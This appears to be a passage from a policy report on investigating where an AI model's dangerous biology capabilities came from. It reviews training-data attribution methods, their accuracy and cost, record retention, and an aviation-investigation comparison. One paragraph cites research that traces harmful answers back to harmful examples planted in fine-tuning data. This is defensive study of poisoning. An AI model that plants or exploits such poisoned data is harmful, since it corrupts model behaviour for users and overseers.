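- z, the training example under suspicion, and q, the query, such as a biology question with its correct answer
- L, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text
- ∇L, the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases
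- H, the Hessian, a table of numbers describing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change; H⁻¹ is its inverse
- ᵀ, an instruction to multiply matching entries in two lists and add up the results.

Dividing H⁻¹∇L(z) by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how far each weight would move if the developer removed z. Multiplying those movements by ∇L(q) then gives an estimate of how much the loss on the query would change. A positive score means the model would answer worse without z, so z probably helped it.

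Including the Hessian can change whether a training example appears to have helped or harmed, even in a model with only two weights. If the query's gradient is (2, 1) and the training example's is (1, −1), ignoring the Hessian gives a score of 2 − 1 = 1, so the example seems to have helped. But if the loss curves four times as steeply for the first weight as for the second, the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and its inverse turns (1, −1) into (0.25, −1). The score becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the example did harm.

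For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training stopped at the point of lowest loss, which rarely happens. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that leave-one-out effects vary between training runs and can miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

Researchers tested three approximate methods by training pairs of small language models. One model in each pair learned from all the data, and the other from a copy without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical feature or stated a particular fact. If only the first model learned the feature or fact, the removed sentences had presumably taught it, so a good method should rank them highly. The methods did tend to find relevant text, but some of the highest-ranked sentences lacked the feature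 under study. An investigator should therefore treat a high-ranking document as a lead, not as proof.

### Tracing a biosecurity score

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a CBRN investigation. They took a model from *Deep Ignorance* that had learned little dangerous biology because its training data had been filtered, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a public biosecurity research dataset. They then used a method called MAGIC to estimate how much each token had improved the model's score on a biosecurity test.

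To check the estimates, the researchers retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest. Its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that attribution can find the text behind a biosecurity score, at least in a short fine-tuning run that researchers control from start to finish.

MAGIC works backwards through the entire training process, so it needs the model's intermediate states. Influence functions need only one checkpoint, but they are less accurate. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 400 different subsets of data. They then measured how closely each method's predictions matched the results:

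| Method | What it needs | Correlation with actual results |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The intermediate states of the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC (influence function) | One checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar (influence function) | One checkpoint | 0.18 |

If a developer keeps only its finished model, investigators cannot use MAGIC, the most accurate method. Even with every checkpoint, they might not succeed, because nobody has shown that MAGIC works on the full training of a frontier model. Even recent tests on larger models use very little data. *dattri-LLM* (2026) measured accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model with 512 passages of 128 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens.

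### Searching the training text

Investigators can also search the training data for text that resembles the model's answer. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Other methods convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they can match passages with different wording. Text search takes little computing power and doesn't require the model's weights, but a match shows only that a document contains similar information, not that the model learned from it.

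Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, measured how often search finds the right source. They trained nine models on thousands of invented encyclopedia articles, so that no other document could have supplied the facts. They then asked the models questions, some with disguised wording. The best ordinary search method placed a correct source among its top ten results 37% of the time, compared with 52% for a ranking system trained for the purpose.

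A search that finds no document containing the answer proves little, because the source may use different wording, the developer may have left it off the manifest, or the model may have combined facts from several places. The queries themselves could also be information hazards, so cleared staff should run them on the developer's premises.

### Retraining without the suspect data

To measure how suspect data influenced a model, researchers can retrain the model without it, and they judge other methods against this one. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call retraining the ground-truth definition of influence in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, and use it to check their own faster method on small models.

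Retraining is expensive even at that scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its attributions this way. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $11,000. Investigators could rarely afford to repeat a frontier model's pretraining, so they would normally either repeat only post-training or experiment on a smaller model. But a smaller model may lack the ability they want to explain.

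Removing data can also give a false negative. If two datasets contain the same facts, the score may hardly change when the developer removes only one. Investigators should therefore use the manifest's list of duplicates to remove all the copies together.

### Provenance tags added during training

A developer could instead train a model to name its own sources. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that gives each dataset a tag. The model learns from every example in two forms, one with just the question and answer, and one that adds a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. After training, an investigator who includes the marker in a prompt gets both an answer and the model's prediction of which dataset shaped it.

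Mo and colleagues tested the method on two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets, one of which concerned hazardous knowledge. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier was right about 98% of the time and required no change to the main model. Built-in tags had an advantage when the answers were single letters, because the other methods in that comparison had almost no text to analyze.

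Choosing between five very different datasets is much easier than choosing between the thousands used to train a frontier model. The model also predicts the tag, so the tag can be wrong, and no tag would exist for a dataset the developer had concealed. The method might still be worthwhile for the small number of datasets at higher Biosecurity Data Levels. A developer would have to decide whether to use tags before training, because it cannot add them to a finished model without training it further.

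### How accurate the methods are, and what they cost

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on several tasks, and no method was best at all of them. In one task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples were hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a gradient-based method called LESS scored 0.63, where a perfect ranking would score 1. When the harmless data included refusals of dangerous requests, its score fell to 0.37, partly because it mistook refusals for unsafe text. WildGuard, an ordinary classifier of harmful content, scored about 0.82 in both versions.

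That result is a warning for CBRN investigations because developers often train models on refusals to dangerous questions. Investigators should also run a biology classifier over the data, although it will find only text that looks dangerous.

Attribution did better at finding the source of a fact. When Jiao and colleagues changed names in the documents to make word matching less helpful, the keyword search method BM25 found 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50 results, and a gradient method found 63%. A method that compared the model's internal representations did just as well with less compute.

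The methods also varied widely in the computing power they needed. In a test of selecting pretraining data, the gradient method used 11 times as much as random selection, while a simple classifier used 1.07 times as much and gave slightly better results. Two influence-function methods could not run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Researchers report almost perfect scores for some newer methods. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses internal representations to trace harmful answers to harmful examples that the researchers had planted in the fine-tuning data. For one model, more than 99% of the method's top ten results were planted examples, against 0.1% for a classic influence function. But the researchers chose the examples to produce one obvious behaviour, which makes them easier to find than scattered passages that each add a little scientific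 skill. Jiao and colleagues found that a simpler representation-based method's score fell from 0.99 to 0.59 when they added misleading refusals.

The methods also often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. The methods belonged to four families, which relied on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of meaning, or shared words. The paper tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on a separate model's measure of meaning.

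Schoenegger and Roth warn that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view of influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a preferred conclusion. For example, a developer might choose one that blames a supplier. Investigators should name at least two methods from different families before they see any results, then check the data they most suspect by removing it and retraining the model.

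### Why a capability may have no single source

In the invented case, removing the notes from version B lowers its score by seven points, shortening the reinforcement learning lowers it by six, and removing the synthetic data lowers it by one. These effects add up to 14 points, but the gap between the versions was ten. The total is too high because the effects of the notes and the longer training depend on each other, so their joint effect is counted twice. Investigators cannot divide the ten points among the three changes without assuming how to share that joint effect.

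Most attribution methods assume that the effect of removing a group of training examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. Quirke and colleagues explain that their methods do this. The assumption is reasonable when the examples contribute independently, but it fails when a skill requires several kinds of knowledge together, as many scientific skills do.

Models also learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed every example of an unusual English construction, such as "a beautiful five days", from a model's training data. The model still learned the construction from related phrases. Similarly, a language model might acquire a laboratory skill from general lessons about planning experiments and correcting errors, even if a biosecurity official wouldn't call any of those lessons sensitive.

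Berdoz and colleagues found that a single training passage could account for much of a factual statement, while the influence on writing style was usually spread over many passages. A CBRN capability probably involves both concentrated and widely spread influences. An investigator might trace a rare technical fact to one document but find no particular source for the reasoning that makes it useful.

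Investigators should be able to conclude in an official report that several causes acted together, or that the cause remains unknown. If the law required them to name a single cause, they would have a reason to blame the newest dataset.

### What to keep, and for how long

The investigation in the example needed manifests, checkpoints, test transcripts and training logs. The laws with retention periods were written mainly for other documents:

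| Rule | Material | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Text that a developer removes from its public documents | 5 years |
| EU Code | Documentation of serious incidents | 5 years |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | 6 months |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Redacted text, and verifiers' reports with supporting material | 5 years |
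| FRONTIER Act, July text | Annual audit report | As long as the developer deploys a frontier model, plus 5 years |

The two AI Act rows apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine, not to every general-purpose model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the Act's logging and documentation duties as preconditions for investigating AI incidents, but argues that investigators need more than compliance provides. Keeping records for six months would not be long enough for a biological misuse case that came to light a year later. None of the American rules expressly requires a developer to keep its checkpoints or a full data manifest.

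Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A checkpoint from which the developer could resume training might take seven times as much space as the 810 gigabytes of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model, because it also holds more precise weights and the settings of the training software. Rough estimates for one large text model would be:

| Material | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| 100 full checkpoints | 570 terabytes |
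| 20 trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes each | 80 terabytes |
| Hashes and labels for 20 billion documents | 3 terabytes |
| One million test transcripts of 16,000 tokens | 0.06 terabytes |

The total is about 650 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, five years of storage would cost about $780,000, or less than 1% of a $100 million training run. Images, video and the checkpoints of a larger model would take far more space.

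The legal and security problems may be greater. Every saved checkpoint is another copy of a valuable model that someone could steal, and an early one may lack the final version's safeguards. Some training text contains personal information or copyrighted work that the developer must delete. A law could let the developer keep such text in restricted storage for investigations only, or require it to keep a hash and a description where deletion is compulsory.

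Retention periods should differ by type of material. Developers should keep manifests, test transcripts and training logs for as long as anyone can use the model and for five years afterwards. They could keep all checkpoints for two years after release, then only those from the start and end of each training stage and from just before and after the first use of sensitive data. User conversations need a much shorter limit, except for accounts under investigation.

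### A comparison with air accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents to prevent more of them. It cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft; those powers belong to a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. International rules state that accident investigations should not assign blame or liability.

A recent case shows how much investigators depend on records. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Congress required 25-hour recorders later that year. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing from the panel, but Boeing could not produce a record of the factory work in which its staff had removed and refitted the panel. An AI developer that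 routinely deletes checkpoints or adds a dataset without recording it could leave investigators with similar gaps.

US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. This protects the Board's analysis and conclusions, but lawyers can still use investigators' factual reports and obtain maintenance records from the airline through the courts. Evidence that a company supplies to a safety investigation may therefore still help establish its liability.

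An AI law could make a similar division. In a damages case, courts would not admit the investigators' conclusions about what caused a capability, but a victim could still ask a judge to order the developer to produce its manifest. Developers would therefore have less reason to fear a frank discussion of causes. The protection should not apply to a developer that falsified or destroyed its records.

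The National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and airlines take part in investigations because they have the necessary expertise, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. AI investigators would need similar help from developers, since the developer may be the only one with the chips and software to repeat a training run. A government institute should choose the experiments and watch the developer carry them out.

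Aviation is a weaker guide to deliberate misuse. Most air accidents are not crimes, and when a crash appears intentional, the NTSB gives up its lead role to the FBI. A person who used a model to work on a biological weapon would face a criminal investigation from the start. The law should therefore specify which agency leads, and whether prosecutors may use statements that a developer's staff made to safety investigators.
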